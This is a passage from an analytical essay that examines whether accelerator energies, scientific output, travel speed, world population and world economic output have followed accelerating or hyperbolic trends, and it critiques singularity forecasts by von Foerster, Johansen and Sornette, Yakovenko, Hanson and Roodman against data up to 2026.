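with E in GeV, B the magnetic field in tesla and R the bending radius in metres. Ordinary magnets stop at about 2 tesla. The LHC's superconducting magnets reach 8.3 tesla and its bending radius is 2,800 metres, which gives about 7,000 GeV per beam. Going further takes stronger magnets, a larger ring or both. CERN's proposed successor would put 14-tesla magnets in a 91-kilometre ring and reach 85 TeV, a level that Holton's line passed in about 1997. Rings for electrons face a stricter limit, because electrons on a curved path radiate their energy away, and the loss per lap rises with the fourth power of that energy.

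Most of the historical rise in accelerator energy came from building bigger machines. According to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018), accelerators have grown about 30,000 times larger and nearly ten million times more energetic since 1932, which leaves a factor of a few hundred for better technology. Technology also cut the cost of each GeV of collision energy 200-fold between CERN's 1959 synchrotron and the LHC, or about tenfold every 20 years. But collision energy on Holton's line rises tenfold every ten years, so matching that rate would have required budgets for record machines to grow roughly tenfold every 20 years.

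The United States tried to build one more large accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas, which would have reached 40 TeV in a ring 87 kilometres round. If it had opened in 2000, it would have been about 15 times below Holton's line, as the Tevatron was, so accelerator energy would have kept growing parallel to the line. The American Physical Society (APS) reports that cost estimates rose from $5.9 billion in 1989 to nearly $11 billion in 1993. Congress cancelled the project that October, after spending about $2 billion. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), an appraisal from the same month, listed escalating cost first among the reasons.

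In *A bridge too far* (2016), the historian Michael Riordan adds the end of the Cold War and the lack of foreign partners to the causes of the SSC's cancellation, and concludes that the project was too big for one country. He thinks a 20 TeV machine, or a billion-dollar extension of an existing laboratory, would probably have survived. This counterfactual can't be tested, but if he is right, the SSC failed partly because it was a twentyfold leap in energy over the Tevatron, and smaller steps would have kept energies rising, though more slowly. The LHC was a smaller step of this kind, which CERN built in an existing tunnel with money from more than 20 nations.

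The Soviet Union had also been building a 6 TeV collider, but the project ended in 1991. Shiltsev (2012), in *High energy particle colliders*, treats its cancellation and that of the SSC as the turning point, and counts five colliders operating in the early 2010s, down from nine two decades earlier.

Plasma acceleration is a possible new paradigm. Physicists have known since the mid-1950s that waves in a plasma, an electrically charged gas, could accelerate particles about a thousand times more strongly per metre than conventional equipment. In recent experiments, electrons gained 10 GeV within 20 centimetres. However, the plasma pushes positrons, the electrons' antimatter partners, out of the beam, and it is difficult to pass a beam from one plasma stage to the next. Plasma collider designs are also expected to produce far fewer collisions than conventional ones. Holton expected rivals to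 leapfrog each other within a few years, but plasma acceleration has not replaced conventional accelerators in about seventy years.

Energy still seems to be a useful measure of progress, even though many newer electron colliders aim for more collisions rather than more energetic ones. Collision rates have risen more than a millionfold since the first colliders, which has been very useful for precise measurement but doesn't make up for the shortfall in energy. For proton machines, Shiltsev and Zimmermann give a rough rule that the mass of the heaviest particle physicists can discover grows as the two-thirds power of collision energy, but only as the one-sixth power of the number of collisions. By that rule, finding a particle ten times heavier takes about 32 times the energy or a million times as many collisions.

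### Price's limit on the size of science

Branching supplies new ideas, but every branch draws on the same stock of people and money. Holton mentioned in passing that a shortage of talent might eventually limit growth. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made such limits central to his argument. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the enlarged edition of his 1963 book, he described how escalation often follows when a quantity nears its ceiling, but he held that science as a whole was on an S-curve and must saturate.

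Price estimated that science had grown 100,000-fold in about three centuries. In *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Pendlebury quotes Price's "fundamental law" that the number of journals doubles every 10 to 15 years, as it had since the early 18th century. The two figures agree reasonably well, since 100,000-fold growth takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 250 years at 15 years each.

His most famous statistic was that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. Steady exponential growth produces this result in every age, so it isn't proof that one age is exceptional. If the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every 15 years, and each lives for another 45 years after starting, the total doubles three times in those 45 years. At any date, then, seven-eighths of all scientists so far are still alive.

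Price argued that the growth of science had a limit because if it grew another hundredfold, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", and they would cost twice as much money as there was. Today in Science History reproduces the passage, which ends by placing "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. At Price's rates, a hundredfold rise takes 66 to 100 years, so growth had to slow before a date between 2029 and 2063. He speculated that it might already be slowing.

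The growth of science has slowed somewhat, but it hasn't stopped. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021) estimated that publications had grown by about 4.1% a year over the whole history of modern science, doubling every 17 years. UNESCO counted nearly 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, almost 14% more than four years earlier. At that pace the number doubles about every 22 years, well above Price's range of 10 to 15. Roughly one person in 900 was a researcher in 2018, so the supply of people was far from exhausted.

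Price therefore seems to have been right that the old growth rate couldn't last, but too quick to suspect that growth was about to stop. The counts also measure only the size of science. Each discovery may take more effort than it once did, in which case understanding grows more slowly than the number of papers. Price's argument about the limited number of people assumes that only people do science. Machines that join the research community, as in Solomonoff's model, would remove that limit but not the limit on money.

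### Travel speed and envelope forecasting

In the 1960s forecasters such as Robert Ayres turned the envelope into a working method. They extended the curve that ran across successive aircraft technologies, rather than the curve for propeller aircraft or jets alone. The method is attractive because a forecaster needn't know what the next technology will be. A reader's letter in The Scientist's *A Plot In Time* adds that forecasters also use such plots to judge when a new technology is due. But the method assumes that a successor will arrive on time, so its forecasts can't count as evidence that successors keep arriving.

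Travel was a natural subject, since speed is probably the most decisive measure of a transport system, as Grübler (1990) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*. The envelope has fit everyday travel quite well. Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer (2000) report in *Toward Green Mobility* that people in very different societies travel for about an hour a day, so the number of kilometres they cover in a day is roughly their average speed in kilometres per hour. In the United States that distance has grown by 2.7% a year since 1880, as faster modes replaced slower ones. Without walking, the growth rate is 4.6% and the doubling time is 15 years instead of 26. Growth is exponential in both cases, and these averages show no sign of a shrinking doubling time.

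Ausubel and colleagues expected magnetically levitated trains to be the next step. Only a few maglev lines operate today, but the forecast covered 50 to 100 years, so it could still come true.

The airspeed record, by contrast, stopped rising in 1976, when the SR-71, an American spy plane with jet engines, set the current record of 3,530 km/h. In 1939 a propeller aircraft had held the record at 755 km/h, so the record speed had doubled about every 17 years. At that rate, three more doublings would have brought it to about 28,000 km/h by 2026.

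Engineers already knew how to build faster craft. Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth at close to 28,000 km/h in 1961, and in 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from under a bomber's wing, had flown at more than 7,200 km/h. If spacecraft count as the next paradigm after jets, speeds reached the envelope 65 years early. If they don't, the envelope ended in 1976. The curve doesn't show which description is right, and neither would have helped an airline plan its fleet. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until its operators retired it in 2003, and no airliner since has flown even half as fast.

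## World population

Estimates of world population go back thousands of years, while the records for accelerators and aircraft each cover less than a century, so the population estimates could show a much longer run of shrinking doubling times. They also led to the most famous forecast of a mathematical singularity, whose predicted date, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the logistic curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow this curve because crowding makes them compete, so their percentage growth rate falls as their numbers rise. The researchers suspected that people were different because they can communicate and form "coalitions" against nature. A larger coalition might make life safer and better for its members, in which case the growth rate would rise with population.

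To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population between AD 0 and 1958, removed any that seemed to copy others, and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. The exponent is close enough to 1 that this is almost a plain hyperbola. Population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

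The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the choice of day was a joke. The published margin of error was five and a half years either way. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act on population growth.

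### How the forecast fared

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 7% low |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 | 12% low |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 | 7% low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 13% high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |

For about three decades the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, who followed the forecast for many years, published a check on it titled "Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. The formula's figure overtook the real population soon afterwards.

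The formula's accuracy in those decades is weaker support for a hyperbola than it appears. Under the formula, the 1960 population would double in about 34 years. An exponential with a constant 34-year doubling time gives the same population as the formula at both the start and end of that period, so a forecast that assumed a constant growth rate could have done equally well.

The growth rate also fell below the formula's well before the population did. It peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970 and then declined, while the formula's rate passed 2.1% by 1980 and reached 3.7% in 2000. Population stayed above the curve into the 1990s only because of its earlier lead. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

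The World Bank put world population at 8.06 billion in 2023. It has since grown by a little under 1% a year, which implies about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026.

### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for hyperbolic population growth is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas help feed more people. Von Foerster and colleagues had only a general argument about cooperation. The economist Michael Kremer turned the explanation into a model in 1993. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) restates it in three equations, where L is population, Y is total output and A is the level of technology.

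1. Y/L = ȳ. Output per person stays at subsistence level, ȳ, because people turn any surplus into more children.
2. Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of workers less than doubles output, since land is limited.
3. dA/dt = BLA. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and each idea improves existing technology by a certain percentage.

The first two equations fix how many people a given technology can support. Substituting one into the other makes L proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is one-third, for example, population grows as the square of technology, so a 1% improvement supports 2% more people. The third equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population. Together they give

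dL/dt = ((1−α)/α) B L²

which is the hyperbolic equation with r = 2. Twice as many people means twice the percentage growth rate.

This result can still hold if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In that case, the third equation becomes dA/dt = BLA^φ with φ below 1, and growth is still hyperbolic as long as φ + (1−α)/α is greater than 1. With α at one-third, φ can be anything above −1, so ideas could become a good deal harder to find without removing the singularity. The first assumption, that people always turn extra food into extra people, is more fragile.

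Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC, compiled by archaeologists and anthropologists. According to Johansen and Sornette, the growth rate rose roughly linearly with population, as the model requires. This is a better test than extending a curve through time because it checks the proposed relationship directly. But it does not test the mechanism, since anything else that sped up growth over the same period, such as a slow improvement in climate or in resistance to disease, would also produce faster growth at larger populations.

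A second test compares four regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology should have advanced faster in regions with more people. Progress was fastest in Eurasia and Africa, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order by population. Because all four regions had the same amount of time, the comparison helps separate the effect of population from that of time. But a random ranking of four regions would match the prediction one time in 24. Eurasia also had more kinds of plants and animals suitable for farming, which could have produced both the larger population and the faster progress.

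The pattern is less consistent at the regional level. A few places in particular periods, such as Song China and England during the Industrial Revolution, produced a large share of major inventions, while other populous regions produced far fewer. Population may determine the number of potential inventors, but institutions and communication seem to affect how many of them invent anything.

### Why the feedback stopped

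Even a population that used every surplus to raise more children would have fallen behind the formula. The fastest-growing countries have grown by close to 4% a year from births alone, and the formula's growth rate passes that in about 2002. New people also take about two decades to grow up and start having ideas. By Ord's theorem, this minimum generation time rules out an infinite population. Such a limit alone would have led to steady, very fast exponential growth, but growth began to slow at only about half the rate the limit allows.

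The reason was the *demographic transition*, a shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Before the transition, women have many children, many of whom die young. Better food, sanitation and medicine then bring death rates down while birth rates stay high, and population grows quickly. Later, as people become richer and better educated, they choose to have fewer children, and growth slows. The record growth rates around 1970 came when much of the world was in the middle phase, so they were partly a one-off effect of falling death rates and may owe less to the feedback between people and ideas than the close fit suggested.

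The first of Kremer's equations no longer holds when people have fewer children. Better technology still raises output, but parents use the gain for a higher standard of living and more schooling for each child. Population no longer rises with technology, so there are not more inventors to speed up the next advance.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing smaller families. This is true of the formula, but the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would hold population steady by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children. Von Foerster and colleagues expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned measures others had suggested, such as heavy taxes on large families. In most countries birth rates fell without any such tax.

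Birth rates are still falling. A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026), summarises an August 2026 paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that women now have an average of about 2.2 children or fewer. That is close to the number needed to keep population constant in the long run. They expect population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the United Nations in 2024 forecast a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Birth rates are also falling fast among poorer and less educated people, so rising incomes can't be the whole explanation.

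#### Was the singularity cancelled?

In the Slate Star Codex essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that technology advanced ever faster because there were ever more people to advance it. In his account, when population left its hyperbolic path, economic growth stopped accelerating too, because machines could replace farm workers but could not invent things.

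The essay also explains why living standards began to rise, an explanation Alexander credits to Paul Christiano. While technology improved slowly, population could always catch up, and people stayed near subsistence. Once output grew faster than population could, income per person had to rise. On this account, the Industrial Revolution could have been the point on an existing curve at which the gains started going to living standards.

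1960 is too precise a date for the end of hyperbolic growth. Alexander writes that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961, but the growth rate kept rising until about 1970, and population was above the formula's prediction until the 1990s. He also attributes the inventor mechanism to von Foerster, but von Foerster's paper is about communication and cooperation.

A more serious difficulty is that the supply of inventors depends on the share of people who do research as well as on total population. Between 2014 and 2018 the number of researchers grew about three times as fast as population. Alexander accepts that this share has been rising, and argues that ideas have become harder to find at the same time. A rising share can make up for slower population growth for quite a long time, but not forever, because it can't exceed 100%. The essay leaves open whether AI systems could take over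 as the growing supply of researchers. The population data seem to show that one feedback loop has stopped, but they don't rule out another.

### A singularity around 2052

Johansen and Sornette already knew that population growth was slowing when they published their own forecast in 2001. They began with a logistic equation whose ceiling rises faster than the population does, a simpler relative of the delayed-ceiling model that Sornette later built with Yukalov. The ceiling then never catches up with the population, and growth follows

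p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^z

where p is population, t_c is the date of the singularity, z is negative, and A and B are constants.

This curve reaches infinity in 2078 when fitted to United Nations figures for AD 0 to 1998. Johansen and Sornette then added waves leading up to the singularity, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. This version, which resembles a stack of ever-shorter S-curves, reduced the typical error to about a quarter and moved the date to 2056. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, with a few points added or removed at either end. Seven gave similar results, which they summarised as 2052, give or take 10 years.

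A separate fit to two centuries of the Dow Jones share index gave 2053. Johansen and Sornette also examined world output, but showed only that curves ending in 2040, 2050 or 2060 all matched it reasonably well. The agreement on a date is therefore between population and American share prices. It also depended on some selection, because they considered the parameters of most of the Dow fits implausible and kept only five.

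The population data provide very little evidence for the waves. Only three of the estimates are for dates before 1500, and the first full wave depends on those three, since at the fitted ratio it lasts from AD 0 to about 1320. The formula also has seven adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit much weaker evidence.

To explain why growth had been slowing since 1970, Johansen and Sornette compared population to a coin spinning on a table. The coin wobbles faster and faster, and in an idealised equation the rate becomes infinite, but friction and air resistance stop it just before then. They argued that similar limits prevent any real system from reaching a singularity, and that the slowdown meant humanity was already entering a transition to a new regime. The peak in 1970 came about 80 years before the predicted singularity, a gap of only 4% of the period they studied.

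That percentage depends on starting in AD 0. If the period starts in 1700, when fast growth began, 80 years is nearly a quarter of it. The explanation is also hard to test, because growth would also slow before the singularity if the curve had been a large S-curve all along. Their numerical forecasts have been poor. Without the waves, their best exponent implies population growth of more than 5% a year by late 2026, over five times the real rate. They expected the Dow to reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020, but it ended 2020 near 30,600 and didn't close above 40,000 until May 2024.

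Their theoretical work is more useful. With population held constant, they let technology A and capital K (machines and buildings) help each other to grow:

dA/dt = bA^θK^β and dK/dt = aA^(1−α)K^α

Here a and b are constants, and θ and β measure how strongly existing technology and capital speed up research. Technology and capital both go to infinity at a finite date if θ + β is greater than 1, even if neither θ nor β exceeds 1. Two feedbacks that are each too weak to cause a singularity can therefore cause one together. This matters for Alexander's argument because hyperbolic growth then doesn't strictly require a growing population. The model doesn't show whether θ + β is above 1.

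### A break around 1700

One hyperbola may not describe the whole of history in any case. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. Yakovenko, a physicist, used the logistic equation with its minus sign changed to a plus:

dN/dt = (N/T)(1 + N/N_B)

While N is far below N_B, the bracket is close to 1 and population grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.7T. Once N is well above N_B, the second term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic. One such curve fits the data up to about 1700, with T at 2,800 years and N_B at 390 million people. Fitting the later data requires a second curve, with T at 593 years and N_B at 443 million.

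| Period | Pattern of growth | Where the curve leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BC | exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | no singularity from this pattern alone |
| 3000 BC to AD 1700 | slowly accelerating | infinite in 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | close to a pure hyperbola | infinite in 2030 |
| since 2000 | slowing | peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 |

The two curves cross in 1693, and at that point the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. If the earlier curve had continued, the world would now have about 800 million people.

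Yakovenko shows the later hyperbola by plotting 1/N instead of N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line sloping down to zero. The singularity is the date at which the line would reach zero. A straight line is easier to judge by eye than a curve on the usual logarithmic plot. The data lie close to such a line from about 1800 to 2000, then bend above it. But population rose only from about 0.6 billion to 6 billion between 1700 and 2000, which is fewer than four doublings. The evidence for a pure hyperbola therefore covers far less growth than "all of history" suggests.

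Yakovenko attributes the break to fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000. The two are certainly connected, but their proportionality doesn't show that fossil fuels caused the break. Any two quantities that curve upward over the same three centuries will look roughly proportional. Also, few people outside Britain burned much coal in 1693.

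The forecast of a peak in 2030 is weaker still. To stop 1/N from reaching zero, Yakovenko replaced the straight line with a curve that falls, turns and rises again symmetrically. Any data fitted this way will show a peak at the singularity date, followed by a decline that mirrors the rise. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier rounded off the hyperbola into an S-curve that levels off without declining. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because it puts the fastest growth, in people added per year, at the singularity date of 2030, whereas the actual peak in growth is already well in the past.

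Yakovenko's own curve now fits poorly too. It puts population growth in late 2026 at only about 0.3% a year, roughly a third of the real rate, and the world probably already has more than 8.23 billion people.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Nobody counted the world's population before modern times. Historians have partial counts for some farming societies, such as the Chinese census of AD 2, which recorded nearly 60 million people. Elsewhere they work from tax records, the number and size of settlements, or the amount of land under cultivation. For hunter-gatherers, archaeologists often multiply the habitable area by the population densities of recent foraging peoples. Johansen and Sornette note that the published world totals for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model. A smooth curve through such figures may partly reflect the smoothness of the models.

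Estimates of the world's population at AD 0 differ widely. The formula of von Foerster and colleagues gives 95 million people. The 24 estimates they used had a typical deviation of 7% from the curve, so none can have been much more than a third away from it, and the one for AD 0 was probably below 150 million. Johansen and Sornette, using later United Nations figures, put the total at about 300 million. Yakovenko's curve, fitted to another database, gives about 190 million. Population grew more than fivefold between AD 0 and 1650 if it started at 95 million, but only doubled if it started at 300 million.

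Von Foerster's formula does poorly before AD 0, when the original data start, although Alexander writes that it fitted near-perfectly from the Stone Age onwards. The formula gives 16 million people in 10,000 BC, more than three times the 4.5 million in Yakovenko's data. At another date it is two or three times too low, so it does not capture the shape of early growth.

The early population figures have little effect on the date of the singularity, which makes the forecasts less vulnerable to errors in those figures but means the fits offer little support for claims about ancient history. Johansen and Sornette's date hardly moved when they dropped every estimate before 1500, but it changed substantially when they dropped the figures after 1970. As published, their simpler curve gives only about 11 million people in AD 0, against roughly 300 million in their data, which shows how little that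 point influenced the fit. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, but he would have needed estimates that scholars reconstructed a thousand years later.

Any reasonable choice of figures shows that world population growth accelerated. If the world had between 100 and 300 million people in AD 0, the average doubling time over the next sixteen centuries was between 600 and 1,700 years. The doubling from 2 to 4 billion took 47 years, from 1927 to 1974. The ancient figures are too uncertain to show whether population followed one accelerating curve between those dates or switched from a slow curve to a fast one.

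## World economic output

Economists who study gross world product also disagree about whether it follows one accelerating curve or a series of separate ones. Output has one advantage over population as a proxy for capability, because it also counts the gains that raised living standards.

The early output figures are not independent evidence, though, because they depend on population estimates. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so historians estimate output by multiplying population by a nearly constant income. In the series that David Roodman studied for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, world output in 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 each. Any error in the ancient population estimate therefore causes a proportional error in output.

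### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson divides the series into *growth modes*, long periods that each have their own roughly constant growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, took 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC and first fitted a plain sum of exponentials:

Y = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

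Here Y is output, t is time, each D is a doubling time and each c is the starting size of its term. A fast-growing term can start too small to notice for thousands of years and then outgrow all the others. Four terms fitted well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history, and seems to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows.

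Hanson therefore preferred a second version with three modes and adjustable transitions. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, together they produce

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, as when two ways of life compete for the same land and labour, and a smaller a makes it more gradual, as when they help each other. The last column of the table shows how long the new mode takes to go from 10% to 90% of the weight in the overall growth rate, calculated from the formula.

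| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the previous mode | a | Length of transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 | about 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 | about 430 years |

The farming transition was much sharper than the industrial transition, although it looks slower. It took fewer than three of farming's doubling times, while the industrial transition takes nearly 70 of industry's doubling times and is only about half finished.

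According to Hanson, some part of the economy is nearly always growing much faster than the whole, and it nearly always follows an S-curve, slowing down once the size of the whole economy limits it. Very rarely, a fast-growing part changes the economy so thoroughly that everything else speeds up to match it, starting a new growth mode. Science may have been such a part, since the number of journals was already doubling about every 15 years in 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

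Each mode grew between 140 and 250 times faster than the one before. (Hanson gets a third ratio, about 150, by treating the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting.) Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives the next mode a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper describes this doubling time in days.

A change like that would give very little warning. The next transition would take about three years if it were as gradual as the industrial one, relative to its own doubling time, and six weeks if it were as sharp as the farming one. In Hanson's illustration of the gradual case, the new mode raises the world's growth rate in 2041 by a barely noticeable 6% of its previous value, but by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

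This is an extrapolation from three ratios, one of which isn't about economies. Its timing is even less certain. His preferred model put the next transition at dates from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumed to be constant from mode to mode, and two of those dates had already passed when he wrote.

### One curve with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, instead treats all of history since 10,000 BC as one process. The model is

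dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σY^(1+B/2)dW

The first term is the feedback from society reinvesting part of its output Y, set by s, in the sources of further output. The second covers steady gains or losses such as wear and tear. In the third, dW is a random shock and σ sets its size. Without the last two terms, this is the power-law equation with r = 1 + B, so growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above zero.

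The shocks matter because their effects last. A plague that lowers output in one century leaves fewer resources for the next, and an early invention speeds up later growth. When Roodman simulated history repeatedly from the same starting point, output exploded by 3000 BC in one run and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others.

Roodman estimated B at 0.55, give or take 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In the fitted model, starting from actual output in 2019, the chance of never reaching infinite output was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

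The equation has some grounding in economics, which Roodman illustrates with a simple economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Each step below covers one generation.

1. The economy reinvests enough to add one unit to every input, so each is now 2. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output is 4.
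2. Reinvestment is now four times as large. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output is 6 × 6 = 36.
3. Each input rises from 6 to 42, and output is 1,764.

Output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. Growth accelerates because of technology, since any number of factories can use the same idea at once. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled every generation.

Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman shows that if output feeds back into every input, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion in the model turned into a collapse. He therefore reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable in either direction, not as a literal prediction.

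### Comparing the two readings

One way to compare the readings is to plot growth against size instead of time. Each point shows the average growth rate between two neighbouring estimates against output at the start of that interval, with both axes logarithmic. Separate exponential modes appear as flat steps with jumps between them. Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line whose slope is B.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* made a plot of this kind and found that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. That means a slope near 1, well above Roodman's 0.55, although any slope above zero leads to a singularity. This kind of plot has the advantage of needing no end date. Roodman's best-known graph instead plots output against the number of years left before 2047, on a logarithmic scale. This scale gives the 90 years from 1947 to 2037 as much room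 as the nine millennia before 1047, and it makes the farming and industrial revolutions look like small bumps.

A second comparison asks which curve passes closest to the data, with a penalty for flexibility. Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for four exponentials and 1.7% for the three-mode version, against 10% for the best plain hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Each of his versions has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola needs only about three. A standard score for n data points, p adjustable numbers and a typical error E is

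n·ln(E²) + p·ln(n)

and lower is better. With 54 points, the four exponentials score about 95, the three modes about 89 and the hyperbola about 261. The penalty for Hanson's five extra numbers is only 20 points, so on this score the modes win easily.

However, the score treats every data point as an independent test, which these aren't. If output is below the curve in 1400, it will probably be below it in 1450 too, and Hanson notes that his leftover errors rise and fall over 500 to 1,500 years. Roodman's shocks address this problem because his model predicts each observation from the one before and lets the errors carry forward. Hanson's modes contain no shocks, so the two models haven't yet been compared on equal terms. Hanson also chose the number of modes after seeing the data, and the score doesn't adjust for that.

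Predicting data left out of the fit is a harder test. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, Hanson's four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred three-mode version predicted only 22-fold, because it had the industrial mode taking over in 2060 instead of 2020.

Roodman made 14 such forecasts. For each date from 1600 to 2019, he fitted the model to earlier data only, simulated many futures, and checked where the real figure fell among them. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier high figures. If the model were right, there would be about a 1% chance of three consecutive results above the 90th percentile anywhere among 14 forecasts. The last four figures, all since 1990,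 were low relative to the simulations.

The industrial revolution was more sudden than a single noisy hyperbola allows, which favours separate growth modes. Roodman accepts that the 19th century seems to have broken with the past. A strength of the model is that it could fail this test, since most people who have drawn a curve through world history have not said how large an error would count against the curve.

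### Too little data before 1500

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) doubts that the evidence on early growth can support a hyperbola. He tested the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century, and found almost no evidence for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth explains that at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

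The early population figures are too uncertain to show whether growth sped up or slowed down after AD 1. Suppose the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 450 million in 1500. If it had 200 million in AD 1, growth averaged 0.039% a year before that date and 0.054% after it, so it accelerated. If it had 300 million, growth averaged 0.043% before and 0.027% after, so it slowed down. Published estimates for AD 1 differ by more than 100 million.

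Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that economists hadn't used, including population estimates based on radiocarbon dates. The better-grounded datasets, if anything, weighed slightly against hyperbolic growth. But he was testing strict proportionality (a B of 1), and rejecting that wouldn't rule out a smaller B such as Roodman's.

In a reply to Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use. But he argued that without them, people should fall back on whichever explanation was more plausible to begin with, which he thought was continuous acceleration with random variation. Three separate exponentials need more parameters, and they fit the data since 1500, the only reliable part, very badly.

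That last point is evidence against an abrupt switch, but not against Hanson's version, in which the industrial transition takes more than four centuries. Growth that rises steadily from 1500 to 1900 could be part of a hyperbola or one slow step. I don't think the data can distinguish between the two, and the choice depends mostly on whether one finds historians' accounts of distinct revolutions convincing.

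Another commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that, since industries seem to grow quickly, level off and often decline, history as a whole might also consist of a few large S-curves. Christiano replied that the adoption of a technology is S-shaped because it can't exceed 100%, but productivity in semiconductors, farming and batteries has improved fairly steadily for decades.

Neither reading makes further acceleration implausible. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, nobody disputes that the industrial period is far shorter than earlier periods and has had far faster growth. If a new growth mode caused this faster growth, another could follow. Roodman points out that a series of Hanson's modes would also end in a singularity, because each would be much shorter than the last.

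### The end of the acceleration

World output grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, faster than in any earlier period of that length. It has not sustained that rate since. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year, and has grown by a little under 3% a year since then, including the pandemic.

All the fitted models expected more than this. The table extends each one to 2026.

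| Model | Growth rate in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's four exponentials | 4.7% |
| Hanson's three modes | 5.9% |
| Roodman's fitted curve | about 9% |
| Actual | about 3% |

Roodman's curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037. It puts output at roughly $135 trillion in 2026, but actual output is about $90 trillion in the same dollars. Seven more years of ordinary growth have made 2047, his projected date for infinite output, a good deal less likely than it was in 2020. Growth has also fallen short of Hanson's preferred model, in which the industrial mode should by now be moving the economy towards doubling every 6.3 years.

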